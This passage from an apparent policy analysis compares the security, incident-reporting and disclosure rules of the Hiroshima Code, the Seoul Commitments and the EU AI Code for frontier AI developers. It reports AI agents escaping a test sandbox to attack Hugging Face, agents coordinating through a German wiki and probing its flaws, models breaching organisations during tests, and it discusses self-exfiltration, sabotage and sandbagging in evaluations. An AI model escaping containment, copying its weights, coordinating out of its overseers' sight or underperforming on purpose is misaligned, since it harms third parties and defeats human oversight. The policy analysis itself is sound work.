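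Developers generally choose their own evaluators under all three texts, and the pledges leave that choice with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can favour an evaluator it expects to be lenient, and it can end a voluntary arrangement. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation on the most advanced AI should include embedded evaluators.

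## How well must model weights be protected?

A developer's filters, usage rules and monitoring protect people only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model elsewhere without those safeguards. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Training a comparable model costs far more. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

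All three texts mention model weights and insider threats, but only the EU Code requires developers to specify which attackers they are defending against.

### What each text covers

The Hiroshima Code has the broadest coverage. In Action 6 the G7 ask for robust controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards, and say these "may include" securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. That list is optional, but the G7 also say organisations "should" keep and use weights in an "appropriately secure environment with limited access". Organisations should also assess their cybersecurity risks, have a process for managing vulnerabilities and review their security regularly.

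The Hiroshima Code of Conduct calls for a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, "consistent with" the protection an organisation gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. Because "consistent with" ties the standard to the organisation's own practice, a company that is careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still meet that part of the standard, although its programme would not be "robust".

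Algorithms are probably the hardest item on the G7 list to protect. Weights are very large files that a company can keep in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new training technique may exist in code, documents and researchers' heads, and that someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. Experts RAND consulted for the report thought that obtaining such knowledge through people was highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The main defence is to give each employee only the knowledge they need, which goes well beyond the access controls the G7 mention.

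The Seoul Commitments cover only the weights. In AGORA's copy, the companies affirm as a best practice that they will "invest in" cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". A promise to invest doesn't commit a company to any level of security. Paragraph III goes further by requiring each company to explain how it will keep risks within its thresholds, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If theft would push a risk past its threshold, the controls should be strong enough to prevent the theft.

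Weights must still count as "unreleased" when a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights on its own servers. Otherwise, the promise would lapse on launch day, even though a theft would do just as much harm then. A company should also protect the weights of a model it intends to give away until it publishes them. "Proprietary" might seem to exclude those weights, but paragraph III drops that word.

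Under Commitment 6 of the EU Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, signatories agree to protect the model and its physical infrastructure until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted.

| | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, while unreleased | Yes, until public or deleted |
| Algorithms | As an example | No | No |
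| Training data | As an example | No | Only checks for tampering |
| Buildings and servers | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Insiders | Yes | Yes | Yes, including AI models |
| Outside attackers | Not specified | Not specified | Non-state groups and others the developer expects |
| Exemption for weaker models | No | No explicit one | Yes, if a better model is downloadable |

### Which attackers?

Under Measure 6.1 of the EU Code, a signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and "other expected threat actors", and take account of its models' current and future capabilities. The measure introduces the list of attackers with "including", which the Code's glossary says marks a minimum, so no signatory can leave out insiders or non-state groups.

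The glossary defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors that:

- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals;
- spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation;
- have major infrastructure for cyberattacks already, but no existing access to the target.

This is almost word for word the third of five attacker categories in RAND's report, with euros in place of dollars. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, matched each category with a security level (SL), and listed the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need.

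| Level | Attackers a system at this level should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access |
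| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

The EU minimum therefore corresponds roughly to SL3. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts describe the required level only as "robust", which could mean almost any of these levels. But RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, so a company that takes the insider language in either text seriously would need to aim for something close to SL3.

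#### Attacks by states

Moving from SL3 to SL4 mostly means defending against governments as well as criminals, and the EU Code is vague about governments. A Security Goal can cover them only as "other expected threat actors", so a signatory must include a foreign intelligence service only if it expects an attack from one. Even a small team doesn't count as a non-state threat if it works for a state, though defences against ten skilled criminals would stop many such teams. The Code's minimum also doesn't require protection against a criminal group with EUR 5 million to spend.

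A company at the frontier would struggle to argue that no state is interested in its weights. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can carry out the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year. The signatory's security must also make the risks from theft acceptable, whoever the thief is. A signatory that leaves states out of its security goal must still justify in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable.

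But the Code also gives companies a reason to set a low goal, because Measure 6.2 requires signatories to meet the goal they set. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. Among other things, SL5 requires eight independent layers of security and, except for production use, storing the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

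*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a standard for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Neither document shows that a company can reach SL5 today.

If a signatory honestly concludes that a state could steal its model and that the resulting risk would be unacceptable, the stopping rule in Measure 4.2 forbids it to proceed. It is much easier for the company to conclude that such an attack is unlikely, and the Code has no fixed test for when a company should "expect" one.

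### The measures in Appendix 4

The European Commission describes the safety chapter as a set of "concrete state-of-the-art practices", and Appendix 4 is probably its most concrete part. It has 25 objectives in five groups, each with one or more measures for achieving it:

- *General security (4.1).* The objectives are to keep intruders off the network and reduce the risk from deception of staff, malicious software and unpatched flaws. The measures include multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on portable drives and regular updates.
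- *Stored weights (4.2).* The company must know where every copy is and prevent unauthorised copying and access. It keeps a register of devices and locations, sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypts the weights and restricts entry to data centres. As appropriate, it also uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while the model is running.
- *Access through software (4.3).* Only the people and programs that need the weights may reach them, and the company rechecks these permissions at least every six months. It reviews the software for flaws and limits how fast data can leave.
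- *Insiders (4.4).* The measures are background checks, staff training, isolation of models from other systems and checks for tampering with training data.
- *Assurance (4.5).* The company tests its own defences through red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws, and integrity tests of staff. It monitors its networks for intruders and has a team to respond. Independent outsiders review its security if its own expertise is inadequate.

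Limiting the rate of output works because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company limits an interface to one megabyte per second. An attacker using the full allowance would need about 23 days to copy everything, which gives the company time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to reduce the number to a few dozen or fewer. The EU Code of Practice asks companies to limit the number but sets no figure.

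Appendix 4 doesn't match SL3 exactly. It includes confidential computing and integrity tests, which RAND first lists at SL4. But it omits several SL3 measures, such as a second independent layer of security, decoys to expose intruders, and security requirements for suppliers. A company that implemented only the listed measures might therefore fail to stop the ten professionals in its own Security Goal. It would then have to do more, because Measure 6.2 requires whatever is appropriate to meet the goal, and the measures in Appendix 4 are only part of that.

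Signatories to the EU Code must tell the AI Office in the Model Report how far their security aligns with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example but does not require any particular RAND level. RAND describes its lists as information for security teams rather than a compliance regime.

#### When can a developer use other measures?

A signatory can replace any listed measure but must still achieve the objective. The Code of Practice mentions a signatory's organisation and digital infrastructure as possible reasons for a substitution. The signatory must justify the alternative in its Model Report.

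For example, Appendix 4.1 lists 802.1x authentication, which requires devices to identify themselves before joining a network. A company whose staff all work remotely may have no office network to protect in this way. It could instead check the user and device at every request for a sensitive file, since the objective is to prevent unauthorised access. It could not drop the measure on the grounds that its staff are trustworthy.

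Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. An early, much less capable version doesn't need the same protection as the finished model. But signatories have to plan ahead, because a model can improve faster than they can secure a data centre.

### When an open model overtakes a closed one

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. RAND similarly says that once a model's weights are public, securing particular copies has no value.

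Suppose a company releases a closed model in January, when no downloadable model is as good. The company must define a Security Goal and protect the weights in line with Appendix 4. In September, another developer releases an open-weight model that does better on every test. The closed model then becomes exempt from the whole commitment, including the measures against insiders. If the open model only matched the closed one, the exemption would not apply, because the closed model would not be inferior.

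Real comparisons are rarely so clear. The open model might be better at programming and mathematics, while the closed one remains better at biology. The Code doesn't explain how to weigh one capability against another. A company could argue that its closed model is inferior overall, but the rule that each measure be read in light of its purpose supports protecting the model if it is still the best available help with making a pathogen, since a thief would then have a good reason to steal it.

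The comparison also concerns a single version of each model. A version with extra training in finding software flaws may outperform the open model at cyberattacks even though the standard version doesn't, so the company should assess it separately. The company's next model, still in training, would not be exempt either if it were already better than the open one. If all these models share the same servers and staff, the company can relax its security very little in practice.

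The Code does not require the open model's developer to have published it deliberately. Read literally, the exemption could also apply after a thief posts a rival's weights online. This is plausible, since RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A company's duty to protect its own weights would likewise end if a thief made them publicly available.

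The exemption applies only to the Code's security commitment. The company must still test the model, maintain its safety measures, judge whether the risks are acceptable and comply with the AI Act itself.

The Seoul Commitments might stop covering a closed model once competitors have clearly overtaken it, because it would then arguably no longer be frontier AI. This could happen even if all the competing models are closed, in which case a thief could take something from the company that isn't available for download anywhere. The EU exemption avoids this problem because it depends on what an attacker can already get.

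### When the model is the insider

The EU definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by people, "AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. The human examples range from disgruntled employees to senior management. The definition also includes accidental leaks, such as when an engineer puts the weights in a public folder.

A company that uses its new model to write code may give it access to internal files, passwords and powerful computers. The model could then do some of what a dishonest engineer could, such as sabotage the training of a later model or copy its own weights to an outside server. The Code calls such copying "self-exfiltration" and treats it as a reportable incident. Neither of the older texts treats AI as a possible insider threat, and RAND's examples of insiders are also people. The G7 text lists self-replication among the risks to test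 for in Action 1 but does not connect it with security in Action 6.

Appendix 4.4 calls for "sandboxes" to prevent self-exfiltration. These are isolated environments in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. This is sensible, but the objective is only to keep the weights from getting out. An agent that escapes its sandbox to attack another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, may leave its own weights where they are. The signatory would have to treat such an attack mainly as a loss-of-control or cyber risk under the rest of the Code.

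The protection against sabotage is more limited. The only listed measure is to check training data for signs of tampering, which would not reveal a flaw that a model had inserted into the training software. Background checks and integrity tests also have no obvious equivalent for a model. A signatory that relies heavily on AI agents would need further measures to meet the objective, such as having people review the agents' changes to important code.

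## Who must be told when something goes wrong?

When a safeguard fails, the developer is often the first to know and may be the only one. Of the three texts, only the EU Code names an authority the developer must tell, and it specifies what the report must contain and when it is due. The Hiroshima Code asks organisations to "work towards" reporting incidents, and the Seoul Commitments don't contain the word "incident".

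### What the two older texts ask for

Two of the best practices in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text come close to addressing who must be told. The companies promise to "work toward information sharing" and to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The first promise doesn't specify what information will be shared or with whom, and a company can work toward sharing for years without doing it. The second covers reports that companies receive, so a company that pays a researcher for finding a flaw need not tell anyone else about it.

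Some companies have since made the first promise more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The agreement is also between companies, so governments may not receive any of this information.

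The G7's Hiroshima Code covers incidents in Actions 2 and 4. Under Action 2, organisations should monitor for incidents, vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment and take appropriate action. They are only "encouraged" to keep "appropriate documentation" of the incidents that others report to them. Ways of reporting vulnerabilities should be open to a diverse set of people, "where appropriate".

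Under Action 4 of the Hiroshima Code, organisations should share, "as appropriate", what they know about security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They should also report relevant information to the public and share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The G7 don't name these authorities or set a deadline. A developer could tell a few competitors about an incident a year later, decide that no authority needed to know, and still claim to have followed Action 4.

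### The EU reporting duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". When the Code appeared in July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

In Commitment 9 of the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues turn "without undue delay" into a number of days. Signatories send an initial report to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national authorities. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

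| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code allows a longer delay for reporting a death than for reporting a hacked server, perhaps so that authorities can act while an incident can still spread. The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the drafters specified "business days" elsewhere. A signatory can miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

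The initial report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know, then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The company must also describe any related patterns it has noticed while monitoring the model. It keeps its records for at least five years.

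Companies may hesitate to write all this down for a regulator that can fine them. Signatories therefore recognise in recital (j) that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. The firm thinks it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

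#### When does the clock start?

The deadlines start when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", which can be long after the incident. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches dated back to April. Under the Code's wording, no deadline would have been running in the months before Anthropic found them.

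If a company knows that someone used its model in an attack on a power station, and thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the failure, it has to report within two days, even if it isn't certain of the cause. But the EU Code of Practice does not specify who in the company has to be aware for the two days to start. An engineer might recognise the model's traces in a log on Friday, and the head of security might not hear of it until Wednesday.

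A rule based on awareness gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. Measure 9.1 is meant to counter this by requiring signatories to check outside sources such as police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. The measure doesn't specify how often companies should check the outside sources.

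Outsiders who suspect that a company is hiding an incident have few formal options. The AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Staff and contractors can use the whistleblower channel, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider through a third channel, but a member of the public harmed by the model fits neither group.

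#### Near misses

The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they may have to reassess their safety framework if it suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. The AI Office may learn about near misses later, from a report on a serious incident that seems connected to them.

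The glossary defines exfiltration of weights as "access or transfer" by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so an intruder who opens the storage holding the weights but fails to copy them has gone beyond a near miss. An intruder who enters the company's network but never reaches that storage may have caused only a near miss, although the intrusion could be a serious breach for other reasons.

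Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The EU's AI Office will mostly lack this early warning. Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments mentions near misses, though the Hiroshima Code's phrase "security and safety risks" could include them.

#### Is a cyber breach a serious incident?

The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches has a legal weakness, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list them, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025)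 quotes this definition and notes that industry has criticised its vague terms.

A company could therefore argue that a breach without one of these results is not a serious incident, so the five-day deadline never applies. This argument is weak for stolen weights, because weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce are valuable property and their theft harms the owner. The drafters also listed exfiltration by name, which would have been pointless if it never counted as a serious incident. The argument is stronger when an agent breaks in but takes and damages little.

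### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that an intruder copied the weights of its best model the previous week. The model is on sale in the EU, and the developer has signed both the Seoul Commitments and the EU Code. Under the EU Code, the dates would be as follows:

- *Saturday 6 March.* The initial report is due at the AI Office. The developer can leave the thief's identity open, but it must describe what it knows and what it has done, such as closing the route the intruder used.
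- *Saturday 3 April and Saturday 1 May.* Updates are due, assuming that the developer sent the first report on the last permitted day.
- *Monday 10 May.* The developer resolves the incident. It can't get the weights back, but the Code requires it to rectify the harm only "if possible", as well as to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.
- *Friday 9 July.* The final report is due, with the root cause analysis.
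- *July 2032.* The developer may discard the last of its records, if it wrote them in July 2027.

If the thief uses the model to shut down a hospital's power supply on 20 March, and the disruption is serious and irreversible, a new and shorter deadline applies. The developer has two days from learning that its model was involved.

The Seoul Commitments set no deadline for reporting an incident. If a developer can't publish some details, it should share them with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate", but that promise covers how it carries out its safety commitments, not incidents. Still, the theft would show that its security controls had failed, so there is a fair case for telling the government. A developer that told nobody would be acting badly, but a critic would have trouble identifying which commitment it had broken.

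Under the Hiroshima Code, the theft clearly counts as information on a security risk, which the developer should share with other developers and the relevant authorities as appropriate. A developer could hardly argue in good faith that no authority needs to know about the theft of a dangerous model. But the developer chooses which authority to tell, and could report in June instead of March and still comply.

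None of the three texts specifically requires the developer to warn people the thief might attack. The EU Code comes closest because it requires the developer to mitigate the related risks before calling the incident resolved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test, attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was involved. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it confirmed this publicly before the end of July.

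If Commitment 9 applied, the deadline would have been 25 July, five days after OpenAI's finding, or earlier if someone at the company had already recognised that the agents were involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. When it did so doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it met the deadline.

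The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments add little on this question. Action 2 of the Hiroshima Code covers incidents "after deployment", but these agents were in an internal test. Action 4 has no such limit, and an unexpected ability to escape and attack another company is surely one of the "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" it lists. OpenAI's public report fits Action 4 well. It also fits the Seoul commitment to share information, though staying silent would not clearly have broken that commitment.

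#### Does the duty cover an unreleased model?

OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This matters because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

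Lawyers quoted in the press have mostly said that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But a Commission official told Euronews, according to Hardwareluxx, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

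The Code's wording favours the Commission. Signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under recital (a) includes development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI signed the whole Code, so it would struggle to argue that Commitment 9 excludes internal tests. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to a model that the Act exempts.

The exemption may not apply, for two reasons. First, it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company is operating in those conditions, even if nobody planned it. One could reply that "testing in real-world conditions" describes a deliberate trial, not an accident. Second, the agents ran on two OpenAI models, and The Next Web identified one of them as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the reporting duty could apply to the attack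 through Sol alone, because an indirect role is enough.

The timing also limits what the AI Office can do. The reporting duty had existed since August 2025, but the office could not enforce it until about two weeks after OpenAI's discovery. According to Euronews, the office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents because it found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. By mid-October it had not announced that either company had broken the Act.

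#### Misbehaviour without obvious harm

Two other OpenAI cases show how much reporting duties depend on the word "serious". Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board, leaving results and hints for one another. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

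OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though its leadership had known for weeks. By 7 September the Commission had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown any theft or measurable damage, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. It also notes that outside researchers noticed the agents before OpenAI or the AI Office did. If OpenAI considered the incident serious, a delay of weeks would have missed the five-day deadline and probably the 15-day one.

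In the second case, named after the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. In *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv describes the omission as a failure to follow EU rules, but also acknowledges that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

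The European Commission has not yet publicly settled the question. Its draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves aside the duty under Article 55. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template for systemic-risk models, which helps companies that have already decided to report.

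### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took longer to tell the Australian government about an incident involving the country's Medicare portal. It learned of the incident in August 2026 and informed the government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly more than a month later.

This would be too slow under the EU's standards for a serious cybersecurity breach. Even if OpenAI learned of it on 31 August, the five-day limit would have expired on 5 September. OpenAI would have met the 15-day limit for other serious harm if it learned of the incident on 26 August or later.

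Under the EU Code, signatories report incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities under the AI Act, but not to the Australian government. An incident in Australia might not have to be reported to the AI Office either, particularly if the Act covers escaped models only when they affect the EU market. OpenAI could therefore comply fully with Commitment 9 without telling the Australian government about such an incident.

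The Seoul text doesn't help Australia either, because OpenAI's home government is the United States and Australia could qualify only as another "trusted actor" with which the company chooses to share information. The Hiroshima Code fits the case best, because the government whose portal was involved is clearly a "relevant public authority", but the G7 did not say how soon such an authority should be told.

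## What must be published, and what goes only to governments?

Reporting serious incidents does not require a developer to disclose how its model performed in testing, so the three texts also cover routine disclosure. They differ in what developers should tell the public, the authorities and the firms that build products on the model. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments rely mostly on publication, while under the EU Code developers give most of the information to the AI Office in confidence.

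| Audience | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A transparency report for each significant release (Action 3); risk management policies (Action 5) | The safety framework; capabilities and limitations; how the company carries out its commitments (VII) and involves outsiders (VIII) | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (Measure 10.2) |
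| Authorities | Relevant information, as appropriate (Action 4) | Details the company can't publish, as appropriate (VII) | The full framework and Model Report, and other documents on request |
| Firms that build on the model | Clear reports and instructions for use (Action 3) | Nothing specific | Part of the Model Documentation Form, and more on request |

### What the public should see

In Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 ask for transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". Each report should describe the system's capacities, its significant limitations, and its effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy. It should also cover the developer's evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks, and give the results of the red-teaming the developer used to decide whether the system was fit to leave development.

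The words "for example" introduce this list, so a developer could leave out the red-teaming results and claim to have followed the text. Leaving out all the test results would make it harder to call the report "meaningful". The G7 don't define a significant release or say that the report must appear on the day of the release.

The Seoul companies repeat the headline of Action 3 almost word for word. In AGORA's copy, they affirm that they will publicly report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They do not mention a transparency report or list what one should contain. In paragraph VII they promise "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI. Paragraph I is about risk assessment, so the public should learn something about how companies assess their models. But a company could describe its testing in general terms and never publish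 the results for a particular model.

Under Measure 10.2 of the EU Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safety and security measures. A signatory need not publish a Model Report summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, or a framework summary if all its models fall into that class. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

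### Is the EU Code the weakest on publication?

Going by their wording, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments have developers publish unless they have a reason not to, while under the EU Code a signatory publishes only if it has a reason to. A company could argue that the public doesn't need to see anything because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself.

The exemption for similarly safe models weakens this argument, because it would be pointless if publication were hardly ever necessary for other models. The condition also includes the word "assess", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) omits when it paraphrases the condition as publishing summaries "when needed to reduce risks". A summary might reduce no risk directly but still help to assess it, by letting an outside researcher notice that a test was badly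 designed. In recital (e), signatories recognise the importance of engaging civil society and academia in understanding a model's effects. Read this way, Measure 10.2 would normally require a summary for any model more dangerous than those the company has already assessed.

The AI Office could adopt that reading and insist on it. The Hiroshima Code has the fullest list of what a transparency report should contain, but it has no signatories, and nobody can insist that a company publish one. The Seoul promise covers every frontier model, but the company decides what counts as "transparency". For the nine companies that signed both the Seoul Commitments and the EU safety chapter, the condition in Measure 10.2 doesn't cancel their earlier, broader Seoul promise.

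The AI Act, separately from the Code, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The summaries vary so much in quality that AIAL, a research group that studies AI accountability, developed a method in 2026 for scoring how clear and useful they are.

### What may a company keep secret?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk. They can also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only if the harm from revealing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

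The EU Code has similar exceptions for public summaries, but a signatory can remove sensitive commercial information without weighing how useful it would be to the public. A signatory can redact the Model Report only where national security laws that apply to it require this, not to protect commercial secrets.

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct has no secrecy exception for the transparency report. Its request to "safeguard intellectual property rights" is in Action 4, which covers sharing information about incidents and risks. A developer that found a way around its own filters would presumably not have to publish it before repairing them. This is an inference from the preamble, which calls for all the actions to be carried out in proportion to the risks.

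The same information can be both commercially sensitive and important to public safety. For example, a new training technique might make a model much cheaper to run but also make its chain of thought harder to read. Competitors would value the technique, and the loss of legibility would matter to anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning to catch it misbehaving. A company that signed the Seoul commitments would have to weigh secrecy against safety, and could probably disclose the loss without explaining the technique. An EU signatory could leave both out of its public summary, but the Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what to tell the AI Office (Measure 7.5).

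### What goes into the Model Report?

The Model Report is the EU Code's main channel to the regulator, and neither of the other texts has anything like it. A signatory prepares one before it places a model on the market, though it can cover several models in one report if their risk assessments make sense only together. Under Measures 7.1 to 7.5, the contents are:

- *The model.* The signatory describes how it developed the model, what the model can do, how people use it and how its versions differ. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything) and a specification of how the model should behave, such as which requests it should refuse.
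- *Reasons for proceeding.* These consist of a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision.
- *Evidence.* The signatory provides all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explains how it ran and scored each test. It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully drawn out.
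- *Safeguards.* The report describes each safety and security measure, and the limitations of the safety measures.
- *Outside reports.* The signatory attaches or links to any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over publication of their findings. It also explains why it chose those evaluators.
- *The next six months.* This part describes, at a high level, how the company plans to develop the model further, including with the help of other AI systems, and how future models may differ.
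- *Wider changes.* The signatory tells the AI Office about discoveries that could change the risks from AI more generally, such as a much more efficient design.

The evidence must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, a company can't select only the runs that make its model look safe. Reading them can reveal problems that don't show up in a score, such as a model failing a hacking task only because some software crashed.

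Five samples can easily miss a problem, however. If a model deliberately underperformed in one run out of ten, five random samples would have only about a 41% chance of including such a run (1 − 0.9⁵). With 30 samples, the chance would be about 96%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but it might not think to ask if the first five look normal. Signatories must also supply any individual run that materially informs their understanding of a risk, which would cover an underperforming run that the company had noticed.

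The plans for the next six months have no counterpart in the older texts. These plans give the AI Office some notice of models that don't exist yet, though only in outline. Together with the framework's forecasts, they could help the office decide where to focus its limited attention.

Smaller companies can give less detail in their reports. All signatories must keep fuller records, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1).

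### When is the report due?

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. They can provide it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report need only give the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes.

If a company launched a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as Monday 22 March. During those three weeks, the public would already be using the model, and the AI Office could read why the company believed the model was safe but might not see the test results behind that belief.

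After the launch, three rules govern updates (Measures 7.6 and 7.7):

1. If something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a better testing method, the signatory updates the report within a reasonable time.
2. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, for example by giving it access to powerful new tools, it completes the update and a new full risk assessment before it offers the changed version.
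3. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the AI Office gets an updated report at least every six months.

A signatory doesn't have to make the six-monthly update if its model hasn't changed or is similarly safe for every risk identified, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. After confirming an update, a signatory has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

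The exception for an imminent successor saves signatories from writing a report on a model they are about to replace. But a replaced model may stay on the market, and customers may keep using it for a year. The signatory would then have to rely on the first rule to keep its report current.

### What do firms that build on the model receive?

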